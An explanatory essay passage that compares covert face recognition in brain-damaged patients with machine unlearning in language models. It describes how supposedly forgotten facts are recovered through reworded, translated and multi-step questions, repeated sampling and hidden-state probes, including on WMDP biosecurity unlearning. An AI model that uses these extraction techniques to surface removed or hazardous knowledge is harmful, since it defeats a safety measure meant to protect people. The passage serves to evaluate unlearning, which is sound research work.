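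This explanation also suggests that the method should work best for people who have a lot in common. DeGutis and colleagues report that the faces in the one category where PH improved were highly related.

Herschel's arrays would add activation earlier, at the face unit. Pitcher and colleagues propose that different photographs of one person contribute different cues, such as a hairstyle or a typical expression. If six photographs together raise the face unit's activation by half, the person unit in the toy model reaches 0.6 instead of 0.4. Herschel's remarks fit this idea. He thought he had recognised Keir Starmer by the position of his mouth and Margaret Thatcher by the angle of her head. Brain scans also showed that Herschel has face-selective areas, but they responded more weakly than those of people his age.

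A supporter of disconnection could reply that the connection to awareness is only weak, so a strong enough signal can still get through. That would explain PV and Herschel, but the supporter would have to give up the claim that the break is complete, which is what distinguished the disconnection account. The remaining disagreement is about where the weak connection lies.

### A damaged network that relearns quickly

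*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) describes a network that represents Robert Redford's face as a pattern of activity across many face units, and his name and the facts about him as patterns across two other groups. Each unit takes part in the patterns for many people, so no unit represents Redford alone. Hidden units connect the groups, and training adjusts the weights (the strengths of the connections) until a face pattern brings up the matching name pattern, and the reverse.

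When the network receives a face pattern, its units raise and lower one another's activity until the network settles into a stable pattern. The time this takes serves as the network's reaction time. The researchers damaged the part of the network that represents faces, then gave the network versions of the patients' tests.

Farah reports that the network still showed covert recognition after damage that left its naming poor or at chance. It relearned correct face–name pairs faster than it learned new ones. It settled sooner when shown familiar faces than unfamiliar faces, much as PH was faster at matching photographs of familiar people. Faces it could not name still primed and interfered with its judgements about names.

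The explanation is in the surviving weights. A network that never learned a face and one that learned it and was then damaged may both fail to name it. But only the damaged network's weights are related to that face, because they are what remains of a set that used to produce the right name.

To see why this produces savings, suppose that ten connections each add 0.1 to the activation of Redford's correct name, and the network produces a name only when its activation reaches 0.8. Damage removes six of the connections, which leaves an activation of 0.4, so the network fails to name him. If each round of training adds 0.1 to a name's activation, the correct name needs four more rounds. A false name, whose connections start at about zero, needs eight. The network relearns the true name in half the time, even though the damage destroyed more than half of that name's connections.

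The surviving weights help with the other tests too. They push the network towards a pattern it has produced before, so it settles sooner. They may also partly activate the patterns for a person's name and occupation, which can speed or slow a decision about a written name.

Such effects appear only within a range of damage that Farah calls a window. A lightly damaged network can still name faces, and a very heavily damaged one fails the indirect tests as well. Patients such as HJA, who show no covert recognition, might therefore have more severe damage rather than a different disorder. If direct and indirect tests draw on the same damaged system, patients who find faces more familiar should also tend to do better on indirect tests, and some evidence suggests that they do. If covert recognition used a separate route, there would be no particular reason to expect this.

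Farah also cites her experiment with Wallace, in which people without brain damage learned face–name pairs, forgot them over six months and then relearned them faster than new ones. Presumably nothing had cut these people off from an intact memory, so they relearned the pairs faster because a faded memory remained. This is weaker support than the simulations, because ordinary forgetting can be partly a failure to retrieve something still stored.

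### The 1999 exchange

In *Simulating face recognition* (1999), Young and Burton compared the two models on tests beyond the original scope of the 1991 model. They found that the 1991 model usually performed well, while the network by Farah and colleagues simulated only the data it was built for. Young and Burton had helped create the 1991 model, so they were not neutral judges, but their general criticism is still fair. A researcher who can choose the place and size of a lesion after seeing a patient's results may be able to reproduce those results with a model that works nothing like the brain.

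O'Reilly and Farah defended the network in the same year and used the same basic design to simulate several more covert recognition tasks. In their short reply, *Simulation and explanation*, Burton and Young name three issues that still divided the two groups: which findings a model should reproduce, whether it matters that knowledge is distributed across many units, and how to explain provoked recognition. Neither side argued that the patients' recognition was intact.

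Evidence from patients doesn't clearly favour either model. Damage to early visual processing, as in Farah's network, should make both strangers' faces and familiar ones harder to process. It should also delay any response to familiarity, because activation would build up more slowly. FE matched faces and judged ages and expressions about as well as the comparison group, and his brain responded to familiar faces without delay. But if his only problem were weakened links between faces and people, a face should prime related names, and he showed no such effect.

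Other patients differ from FE. Bobes and colleagues mention PHD, who performed very poorly on a standard face test and had an unusually small N170, an early electrical response that is normally larger for faces than for objects. These results look much more like early visual damage, so each model may be right about some patients.

### Criteria for access and storage

Neuropsychologists had already tried to separate lost access from lost storage without a computer model. Warrington and Shallice drew the distinction in 1979, in work on patients who had trouble with the meanings of words. The usual criteria are as follows:

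| What the researcher checks | Expected in access loss | Expected in storage loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The patient fails on a word in one session and knows it in the next | The patient fails on the same words every time |
| Cues | A hint often helps | A hint doesn't help |
| Frequency | Common and rare words are about equally difficult | Rare words are much more difficult |
| Presentation rate | More time between words helps | More time makes little difference |

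A memory that no longer exists can't come back the next day or in response to a hint. Memories of common words may be stronger and so survive more damage. If the problem is a retrieval process that recovers slowly after each use, testing patients at a slower pace should help.

Researchers still use these criteria. In *The semantic storage loss score* (2020), people name 64 pictures and hear the first two sounds of any word they can't find, such as "os" for "ostrich". Someone who has lost the stored concept should still fail after hearing the cue, and should also have trouble matching the word to its picture. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* (2020) notes that a cue can also fail because the person never learned the word. An unlearned model can likewise fail because the original model never knew the fact, so a tester has to check that first.

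By these criteria, Herschel looks like a case of access loss, because his results changed from one session to the next and the arrays sometimes helped him. But Pitcher and colleagues take the same inconsistency as evidence that his recognition system is damaged and unstable. Permanent damage can produce inconsistent results. For example, if a damaged link raises a person unit to 0.45 on average, and the value varies by 0.1 between occasions, the unit will sometimes pass 0.5 and sometimes not.

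Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, accept that the distinction could be useful but find the reported evidence for it "far from compelling". They also argue that every criterion for drawing it depends on a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. Hagoort (1997) found that studies of impaired word meaning had paid surprisingly little attention to how the brain represents meaning, even though one of their main themes was whether representations were degraded or access to them was impaired.

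The toy models show how much the interpretation of these tests depends on the theory. A hint that adds 0.15 to a damaged memory at 0.4 will bring it back, so a helpful cue doesn't prove that the memory was intact. If the route to a word is permanently cut, the patient will fail on that word every time, even though its meaning is still stored. People also retrieve common words more often, which may strengthen the routes to them as well as the memories. If damage to the store makes activation build up slowly, extra time could help as much as it would with a slow retrieval process.

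*Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* (2014) describes three patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects. The patients made errors on the same items in naming and matching tasks, which the paper attributes to storage loss. They also named far fewer of the items they still knew when a photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The paper suggests that they had an access disorder as well, but a partly damaged memory that takes longer to activate could also explain the drop.

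### What success on an indirect test proves

A patient or model that passes a well-controlled indirect test must have kept some information, but the store may still be damaged. Farah's network passed several indirect tests after researchers had damaged the part of it that represented faces.

The residue score has the same limitation. In the example with ten connections, the damaged network needs four rounds to relearn Redford's name, a network that never knew it needs eight, and the original needs none, so r = (4 − 8) / (0 − 8) = 0.5. A network that kept all ten connections but had a blocked input would also score 0.5 if training took four rounds to clear the block. The score measures how far the model is from ignorance on one test, and different kinds of internal change can produce the same number.

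The amount of detail that returns can help separate these cases. If a cue makes an unlearned model correctly give Carmen Montenegro's genre, birthplace and book titles, much of what it learned about her must still be stored. If the model rates "historical fiction" only slightly above "romance", a faint trace would be enough to explain the result.

### What carries over from patients to models

Farah's explanation of savings applies to any network that stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, including a language model. Approximate unlearning starts from the original model's weights rather than random ones. Unless it removes every useful trace of the fact, the resulting weights will still be closer to producing it than the weights of a model that never learned it.

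The idea of a threshold also applies to language models. Suppose a model always chooses the most probable next token, and "I", the start of "I do not know", has a probability of 60 per cent. The answer then won't show that "historical" had a probability of 30 per cent.

The part of the disconnection account about awareness does not apply to models. In a model, "cut off" can only mean that stored information fails to affect some output.

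Another difference is that a stroke destroys tissue according to where the blood supply fails, regardless of which tests a psychologist will later use. Unlearning changes the weights to make the model fail, often on the direct question, and may leave the stored fact almost untouched. Failing the direct question is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge in a model than in a patient. Failing an indirect test also becomes weaker evidence if developers train the model to fail it.

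Over-unlearning is also specific to models. A patient who has lost all knowledge of a face should choose the right name about as often as expected by chance, but an unlearned model may avoid the right name so reliably that the avoidance reveals it.

Skin conductance has no exact counterpart in a language model. It comes from a bodily system that patients don't normally control. The probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers are a less independent measure, because they come from the same output that unlearning often changes directly. A readout of the hidden states avoids that output, but researchers usually have to train it and then show that it didn't learn the fact from its own training examples. Neither measure is tied to personal significance, which makes a patient's skin respond to his wife's face.

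Experiments are easier to control with models than with patients. Once Herschel had seen an array of Paul McCartney, nobody could test him as if he hadn't. But a researcher can run each test on a fresh copy of an unlearned model, so that one test can't affect the next, and can also repeat the unlearning with different settings.

Researchers can also compare an unlearned model with the original, whereas they rarely have detailed measurements of a patient's face recognition from before the injury. With patients, they often have to assume that the undamaged parts of the brain still work as they did, an assumption that Farah criticises in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994). With a model, researchers can list every weight that unlearning changed, but they still can't assume that the unchanged parts behave as before, because those parts now receive different hidden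 states from the layers below.

The retain-only model is a further but imperfect comparison, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will differ slightly. Researchers can train several retain-only models to measure those differences and work out how far above zero a residue score must be to count as evidence of remaining knowledge.

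## Asking an unlearned model by other questions

The easiest indirect test changes the question and leaves the model as it is, so anyone who can prompt the model can run it. But a right answer is less conclusive than Herschel's description of Paul McCartney from his written name, because the model may have inferred the answer from facts in the retain set, picked it up from a hint in the question, or guessed correctly.

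### Rewording the question

Unlearning usually trains against one wording of each question, so the obvious check is to ask for the same fact in other words. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about events that happened after its release, then applied six unlearning methods. They trained and unlearned with one version of each question and kept three reworded versions for testing. Rewording made little difference, with scores on the reworded forget-set questions between 3.7 percentage points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the originals. Most of the methods in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) also resisted questions that replaced a person's name with an alias.

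Telling the model to focus on particular words works better. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) identified the words the original model relied on by removing each word of a question in turn and measuring how far the log probability of the answer fell. Unlearned models that got the answer wrong tended to rely on different words. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to focus on the original keywords, the recovery rate averaged 51.2 per cent for questions about BBC news and 30.7 per cent for questions about Harry Potter.

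The weights were unchanged and the model always output its most probable next word, so many of these answers were probably still stored. But the researchers tried different sets of keywords for each question, which gave the model several chances to answer correctly. They also needed the original model to find the keywords.

### Choosing between true and false answers

TOFU's truth ratio can show that a model favours the true answer even when it replies "I do not know". For each question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the true answer and write five false ones in the same form. The ratio is:

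truth ratio = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) / P(reworded true answer)^(1/length)

Each P is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer given the question, and length is the number of tokens in that answer. The exponent stops long answers from scoring low just because they contain more tokens. The true answer is reworded because training raises the probability of the exact sentence the model saw.

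Suppose the true answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre scores 0.4 after this correction and the false ones average 0.2. The truth ratio is then 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, which means that the model favours the true answer. A ratio of 1 would mean that it favours neither, and a ratio above 1 that it favours the false answers.

This resembles a forced choice because the options are fixed and the model can't refuse the comparison. The false answers work like the decoy names in Bauer's guilty knowledge test. Unlike a patient choosing between two faces, the model doesn't have to pick an answer, because the tester can read both its preference and the strength of that preference from the probabilities.

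An unlearned model can fail ordinary multiple-choice questions without having lost the knowledge they test. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a change in how the model ranks the options is enough, even if its hidden states still carry the answer. In the earlier *Leak@k* (2025), the same group tested a model that had been trained with NPO to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material. It scored 26 per cent on the four-option questions, about chance. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. The chance-level score therefore reflected a tendency to avoid the four options and didn't show whether the model could tell them apart.

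The truth ratio needn't be 1 even for a model with no knowledge of an author. GPT-4 generated each TOFU author's name to suit their birthplace, gender and year of birth, and the questions contain the full name. A model never trained on facts about Carmen Montenegro could still assign a higher probability to her coming from a Spanish-speaking country than from Norway.

TOFU therefore compares the unlearned model's truth ratios across the forget set with those of the retain-only model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test easily distinguished Llama-2-7B trained on the forget set from Llama-2-7B trained without it (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹). But a low p-value doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a model that avoids the true answers will fail the test just as one that remembers them does.

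Two comparisons of unlearning metrics support the truth ratio with some reservations. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) finds that it has high faithfulness, meaning that it separates models with the knowledge from models without it, but names two other metrics as particularly reliable. In *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, the truth ratio was the most robust metric overall, but three others were better at separating the two groups of models.

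### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes nearly all its words but keeps the fact the same. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used a translated version of TOFU to make Llama 3 forget a tenth of the authors in English. They counted the unlearning as successful if TOFU's test gave a p-value above 0.1. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi in its own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in Hindi.

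After unlearning in English, the model failed the test in Hindi only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.04. Before unlearning, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, so much of the forgetting had carried over from English. The model's general performance in Hindi also fell from 0.41 to 0.28, and this damage alone might have shifted the truth ratios. After unlearning in Hindi, the model failed much more clearly in other languages, with a p-value of about one in a million for Italian. Here too, the p-value doesn't show whether the cause was remaining knowledge or damage.

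Shao and colleagues' experiment separates the two more easily because it reports how many questions each model answered exactly right. They unlearned the facts in one language at a time and then asked about them in all ten languages of their benchmark:

| Model | Exact answers in the unlearned language | Exact answers in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Retain-only | 7.4% | 7.4% |
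| Gradient difference | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| NPO | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Averaged over all the pairs of languages, the results give no evidence that the unlearned models kept the facts. These models answered more questions correctly in the other languages, but the retain-only model did better still.

Some results differ greatly from the average. After gradient difference removed the facts in Bengali, answers to English questions still scored 0.519 for word overlap with the truth. The retain-only model averaged 0.208 across the languages and the original model 0.766, so the residue score is about 0.56. Unlearning in English and asking in Bengali gave only 0.009. The original model had learned every fact separately in all ten languages, so its English training may have created a way to recall the facts that unlearning in Bengali hardly affected.

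Translating questions does not reliably recover facts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that only 33 of 1,116 tests (about 3 per cent) with plainly translated TOFU questions passed its threshold for a leak. English prompts designed to extract the facts recovered substantially more.

### Questions that need the fact as one step

A tester can also ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. Suppose a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The tester can ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The model needs two steps to answer, from the person to the country and from the country to the continent. If the first step is gone, the model should do no better than guessing. *Breaking Chains* (2024) tested models this way after they had unlearned single facts.

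Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, extended the method to six types of reasoning. As well as following a chain of facts, a question might require the model to:

- apply a general rule to a particular case
- carry a fact over from one name to an alias
- find what two people or things have in common
- eliminate the alternatives
- reason backwards from something that did not happen

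One study tested three models and six unlearning methods on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The drop in accuracy after unlearning depended heavily on the type of question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one method reduced accuracy by 63.5 per cent on chains of facts but by only 27.6 per cent on backward reasoning.

The researchers then tried to recover answers that the models had lost. One of their three methods was to sample five answers to each question and count a success if any was correct. The table gives the recovery rates in per cent, with single-step questions before the slash and multi-step questions after it:

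| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 / 56.3 | 18.0 / 12.1 | 82.6 / 87.5 |
| NPO | 49.2 / 59.1 | 29.8 / 31.7 | 39.0 / 47.0 |
| Task vector (subtracts weight changes linked to the facts) | 32.6 / 44.0 | 15.9 / 22.2 | 32.5 / 37.2 |
| PALU (flattens the odds of the likeliest words) | 4.0 / 5.9 | 51.8 / 61.3 | 30.3 / 47.3 |
| RMU | 73.5 / 76.3 | 32.1 / 35.2 | 33.7 / 42.1 |
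| Attention shifting (turns attention away from key words) | 78.1 / 66.7 | 96.0 / 87.5 | 90.8 / 90.8 |

The other two recovery methods were keyword emphasis and storing the weights at lower precision, which can undo small changes to the weights. Across all three methods, multi-step questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves the knowledge around it intact.

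Guessing could explain part of this difference. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that has lost Louis Joseph's citizenship will guess the right continent more often than the right country. If it has a 5 per cent chance of guessing the country and a 30 per cent chance of guessing the continent, at least one of five attempts will be right 23 per cent of the time for the country and 83 per cent of the time for the continent. The grading model's instructions make guesses even more likely to be marked correct, because they tell it to accept any response that contains the right answer.

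Elimination questions also contain hints, since ruling out some candidates makes the remaining one easier to guess. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination questions were consistently among the hardest to make a model fail. After attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on questions that apply a general rule rose by more than half. Llama can't have learned the facts from unlearning, so its accuracy on those questions must depend partly on something else.

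### Answers inferred from other facts

A model can also infer an unlearned fact from facts it has kept. Suppose it has unlearned that Anna is Ben's sister, but the retain set includes the fact that Carla is the mother of both. The model can infer that Anna and Ben are siblings, and so can the retain-only model. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the unlearned fact is still stored.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on hidden states, found that related facts can support such inferences even when the model holds them with low confidence. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the sets of supporting facts, or paths, from which a model could rebuild a target. It gives each path the confidence of its weakest fact:

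confidence in a path = lowest confidence in any fact on the path

If a model has a confidence of 0.9 that Carla is Anna's mother and 0.3 that she is Ben's, the path has a confidence of 0.3. The method counts a path as broken when the model has no confidence in one of the path's facts or gets one wrong.

Whether unlearning should break these paths depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a private family relationship removed is exposed whether the model remembers it or infers it. But a developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the forget set should accept the inference, because the retain-only model would make it too. Breaking the path would require damaging a fact about Carla that the model was supposed to keep.

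### Questions that name related people and things

Some facts are easier to reach because they are linked to many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, mapped which people, places and things appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They then scored each question by the names in it:

connection score = sum over the names of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

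The number of steps is the distance on the map from that name to the nearest major figure. A question that mentions one major figure and one person two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models answered questions with higher scores more accurately (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The first unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic continuations, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models became less likely to answer well-connected questions correctly than less connected ones.

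Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to change their scores, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Raising a low score increased correct answers from 11 to 69 per cent after the first method, but reduced them from 13 to 4 per cent after the second. A more specific question may contain a better hint, which could explain the increase but not the reduction. Gradient ascent may have made those names trigger wrong answers.

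The reversal doesn't explain every result. Questions that addressed the model as an authority on the subject had the highest average connection score, yet after gradient ascent they got more correct answers than the plain questions in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The wording must therefore have effects that the score doesn't capture.

### A test modelled on priming

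These questions all ask for the forgotten fact or for something that follows from it. A test modeled on the patients' priming experiments would instead mention a forgotten person in passing and measure whether related words become more likely.

A tester could have the model complete a sentence about a librarian who greets Carmen Montenegro and then unpacks a box of novels. The measurement is how much more likely "historical" is than "romance" as the next word. The tester then repeats the sentence with the name of another forgotten author, one who writes romance:

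priming = log[P(historical) / P(romance)] after Montenegro − log[P(historical) / P(romance)] after the other author

The sentence itself may make one genre more likely, but it does so equally in both versions, so the subtraction removes this effect. If "historical" is twice as likely as "romance" after Montenegro's name, and the two words are equally likely after the other name, the priming effect is log 2. The retain-only model should complete the same sentences, because a name alone may suggest a genre.

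It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on an unlearned model. Shah and colleagues came close by changing which related names appeared in a question. But their questions still asked for the fact, so a better hint or a learned refusal could explain the result. Either explanation would be less plausible for a priming effect in an unrelated sentence.

### Taking many answers instead of one

Most evaluations have the model choose its most probable next token every time, which hides less likely answers. Sampling chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, so if the first word of the true answer has a probability of 30 per cent, the model will start that answer in about three of every ten samples. Once the model has produced the first revealing word, the rest of the answer often follows with high probability.

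Two settings control how varied the samples are. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the total probability. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p mattered more. A high temperature made almost no difference when a low top-p excluded the less likely tokens.

Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, it is the probability that at least one of the k does. To estimate it, they generate n = 200 answers to a question, count the number c that reveal the fact, and calculate:

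leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A fact that appears in only 2 of the 200 answers has a leak@64 of about 0.54. The next table gives averages for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, with the residue scores that follow from them:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@64 | Residue score at 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.844 | 1 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.565 | 0 |
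| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.786 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.692 | 0.46 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.496 | −0.25 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.029 | −1.92 |

Gradient difference and NPO seem to leave real knowledge in the model, because they leak more than the retain-only model, which lacks the facts. BLUR-NPO leaks about half the facts in 64 answers, but this doesn't show that unlearning failed, because the retain-only model leaks more.

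RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its near-zero leakage is a sign of over-unlearning, because the retain-only model leaks much more. The researchers present this low leakage as a success, and it would be one if the only goal were to keep the words from appearing.

The retain-only model's score of 0.565 is a matter of luck and informed guessing. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of guessing an answer, and each sample is independent, the probability of at least one hit in 64 samples is:

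1 − (1 − 0.05)^64 = 0.96

A tester should therefore expect one correct answer in 64 from a model that knows nothing about the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a question, based on a BBC news article, about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The right answer is 669. The retain-only model had not been trained on the article, but one of its 64 answers was 669, probably because the question contained a number very close to it.

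If the retain-only model had the same 16.9 per cent chance of guessing the answer to every TOFU question, its leak@64 would be almost 1. The actual figure is far lower, so the model must guess some answers often and others hardly ever. The questions whose answers it hardly ever guesses are much better for testing.

### Ruling out inference, hints and luck

The best protection against inference is to choose facts that don't follow from one another. A tester who invents people can assign each one a name, birthplace and occupation independently and at random. TOFU fixes many of its attributes in advance but still matches names to birthplaces. An arbitrary four-digit number is safer still, because the chance of guessing it is 1 in 10,000, and 64 samples would include it only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

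Asking the retain-only model the same questions shows how much inference, hints and luck together contribute to correct answers. Both models need the same wording, sampling settings and number of attempts. Comparing how often each model is right is better than checking whether it was ever right. If the correct genre appears in 20 of 64 answers from the unlearned model and 3 of 64 from the retain-only model, luck is a poor explanation for the difference, even though both models were right at least once.

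Decoys help when no retain-only model exists, as is usual for facts from a model's main training. The tester chooses false answers that are as plausible as the true one and counts how often the model gives each. Suppose an unlearned model gives "historical fiction" in 9 of 64 answers about Carmen Montenegro. If it gives that answer as often for romance and crime writers it was also meant to forget, it is probably biased towards the genre. If the answer comes up only once or twice for them, the extra answers about Montenegro need another explanation, such as a hint in her name or a fact that survived the unlearning.

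## Reading an unlearned model's hidden states

An unlearned model may fail to produce an answer in 64 attempts but still have it encoded in its hidden states. Researchers look for it by training a readout, or probe, on the hidden states of one layer. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. A refusal learned in the later layers can't block a probe, but the probe may have learned some of the knowledge it appears to find during its own training.

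### How the output can hide a fact

After the last layer, a language model turns the final hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = e^(score of that word) / sum of e^(score) over all words

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't show where the hidden state lies along that direction.

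Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and the vocabulary has three words:

- score of "historical" = x + 2y
- score of "romance" = −x + 2y
- score of "I", the start of "I do not know" = 3 + 2y

Someone asks for the genre of Carmen Montenegro and then of a forgotten romance writer:

| Author | Hidden state (x, y) | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | (0, 1) | 2, 2, 5 | 4.5%, 4.5%, 91% |
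| Romance writer | (0, −1) | −2, −2, 1 | 4.5%, 4.5%, 91% |

The model refuses both questions, and even its exact probabilities favor neither genre. But y is positive for one author and negative for the other, so a probe that reads y will identify the right genre every time.

The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. If the score of "historical" contained 2.1y instead of 2y, the word would have a probability of 5.0 per cent for Montenegro and 4.1 per cent for the romance writer. A tester comparing probabilities could detect the difference, but someone reading the answers would probably miss it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues call a direction ε-insensitive if one step along it changes all the scores by the same amount to within ε. Here ε would be 0.05.

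Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models tested, has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a direction that shifts every token's score by exactly the same amount is unlikely to exist. But a direction that shifts the scores of the few most probable tokens almost equally would hide a fact nearly as well. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that end in a classifier. Many unlearning methods seemed to succeed mainly because the classifier was no longer aligned with the last layer's features, which a linear probe could still read.

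### What Theorem 1 proves

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a theorem about the gap between hidden states and output. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let S be the meaning of the right answer, R the final hidden state, Z the model's next token and C the context (the prompt and any part of the answer already written). If the two authors in the example are equally likely, I(S; R) is 1 bit and I(S; Z) is 0.

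The theorem splits the hidden state's position along an insensitive direction into two parts. One part, μ, is the average position for questions with a given answer. The other is random scatter around that average, with variance τ². The two bounds are:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

The entropy power, N(μ), measures how widely the averages spread. As ε approaches zero, so does the second bound, while the first does not change. The paper concludes that a model's output can reveal nothing about the answer while its hidden state still contains it.

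The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the first concerns someone who sees the hidden state without knowing the question, and the second concerns someone who already knows the exact context. In the paper's set-up, the context completely determines the hidden state. Given the context, the model's next token adds only the randomness of sampling, so I(S; Z | C) is zero for any ε, and even for the original model, which answers correctly. I(S; R | C) is zero for the same reason, so the gap vanishes if both bounds are conditional on the context.

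A second problem is that the proof assumes the scatter is independent of the context and the answer, but a hidden state that depends only on the context can't vary independently of the context.

We can fix both problems by dropping C from the second bound and assuming only that the scatter is independent of the answer. The scatter then represents differences between questions that share an answer, such as their wording. The proof still works and gives I(S; Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ), which is comparable with the first bound.

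The repaired theorem still relies on the strong assumption that no other direction in the hidden state carries information about the answer, since the output could reveal the answer through that direction. The first bound is also uninformative for facts with a fixed list of possible answers. For example, if the answer is one of two genres, N(μ) is zero, so the theorem guarantees at least 0 bits, while the true figure is 1 bit.

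The surviving proof shows that a hidden state can contain an answer that the output does not reveal. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion more simply. It adds all the original model's features to the hidden layer of any unlearned model and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The new model gives the same output as the unlearned model for every input, but a probe can recover from it whatever it could recover from the original. A score based on outputs alone therefore cannot prove that a fact is gone. Neither argument shows that a real unlearning method leaves a model in this state, which only experiments can establish.

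### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues built a generative probe, which writes an answer in words instead of choosing from a list. They copied the part of the unlearned model that turns the final hidden state into word scores, attached the copy to an earlier layer, and trained it to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They repeated this for each layer, training the probes on 80 per cent of the forget set and testing them on the other 20 per cent. On TOFU, with 20 forgotten authors, that makes 320 questions for training and 80 for testing.

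The TOFU experiments used the unlearning methods NPO, SimNPO and RMU. Another language model judged whether each answer implied the reference answer, and the score was the share that did. With almost every method, the unlearned model leaked more from its hidden layers than from its output.

On MUSE's news articles, the researchers first measured how closely each model's continuation of an article matched the original text. The original model scored 56.3, NPO scored 0.3, and SURE and SAM, two methods designed to be harder to undo, scored 0.0. The paper describes verbatim leakage as near zero for every method, although it reports scores of 13.9 for SimNPO and 22.5 for gradient difference. The probes recovered a substantial amount of the text from several layers. On questions about the articles' content, probes on the final layers scored higher than the models' own outputs.

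For WMDP, the researchers made the biosecurity questions open-ended and had a language model grade how much hazardous knowledge the answers contained. The outputs of models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO contained almost none, but the probes again recovered much more from the hidden states.

One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. The model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, 2000 after SimNPO, and 2001 after SAM. A probe on layer 28 of each unlearned model, three layers before the last, gave 2005.

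A model that had never seen the BBC article could have inferred the year of the stag party from John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers covered widely. The model may therefore have inferred the year, even though this looks like a fact that survived inside the model and never reached the output.

### The missing retain-only model

Reisizadeh and colleagues showed that probes extract more from unlearned models than appears in the models' outputs. They compared the unlearned models with the original but did not probe a retain-only model on any of the three benchmarks. Training the same probes on a retain-only model would show how much of the surplus they can extract from a model that never saw the forget set.

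In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which studies image classifiers, a linear probe identified the forgotten class 98.2 per cent of the time in the original model and 45.1 per cent of the time in a model retrained without that class. The retrained model had never learned the class, but it had learned features of similar images that the probe could use. After an unlearning method called Amnesiac, the probe scored 74.7 per cent, a large surplus over the retrained model. Subtracting the retrained model's score from both of the others gives a residue score of (74.7 − 45.1) / (98.2 − 45.1), or 0.56, so the unlearned model kept just over half of the original's surplus rather than three-quarters.

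Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend retraining several models from different random starting points and using the range of their probe scores as the target for each layer. A score above that range suggests hidden knowledge, and a score below it suggests over-unlearning. They tested 14 ways of making a small image classifier forget the digit 3. Almost all the methods reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6 per cent or less, but no approximate method scored within the range on every probe.

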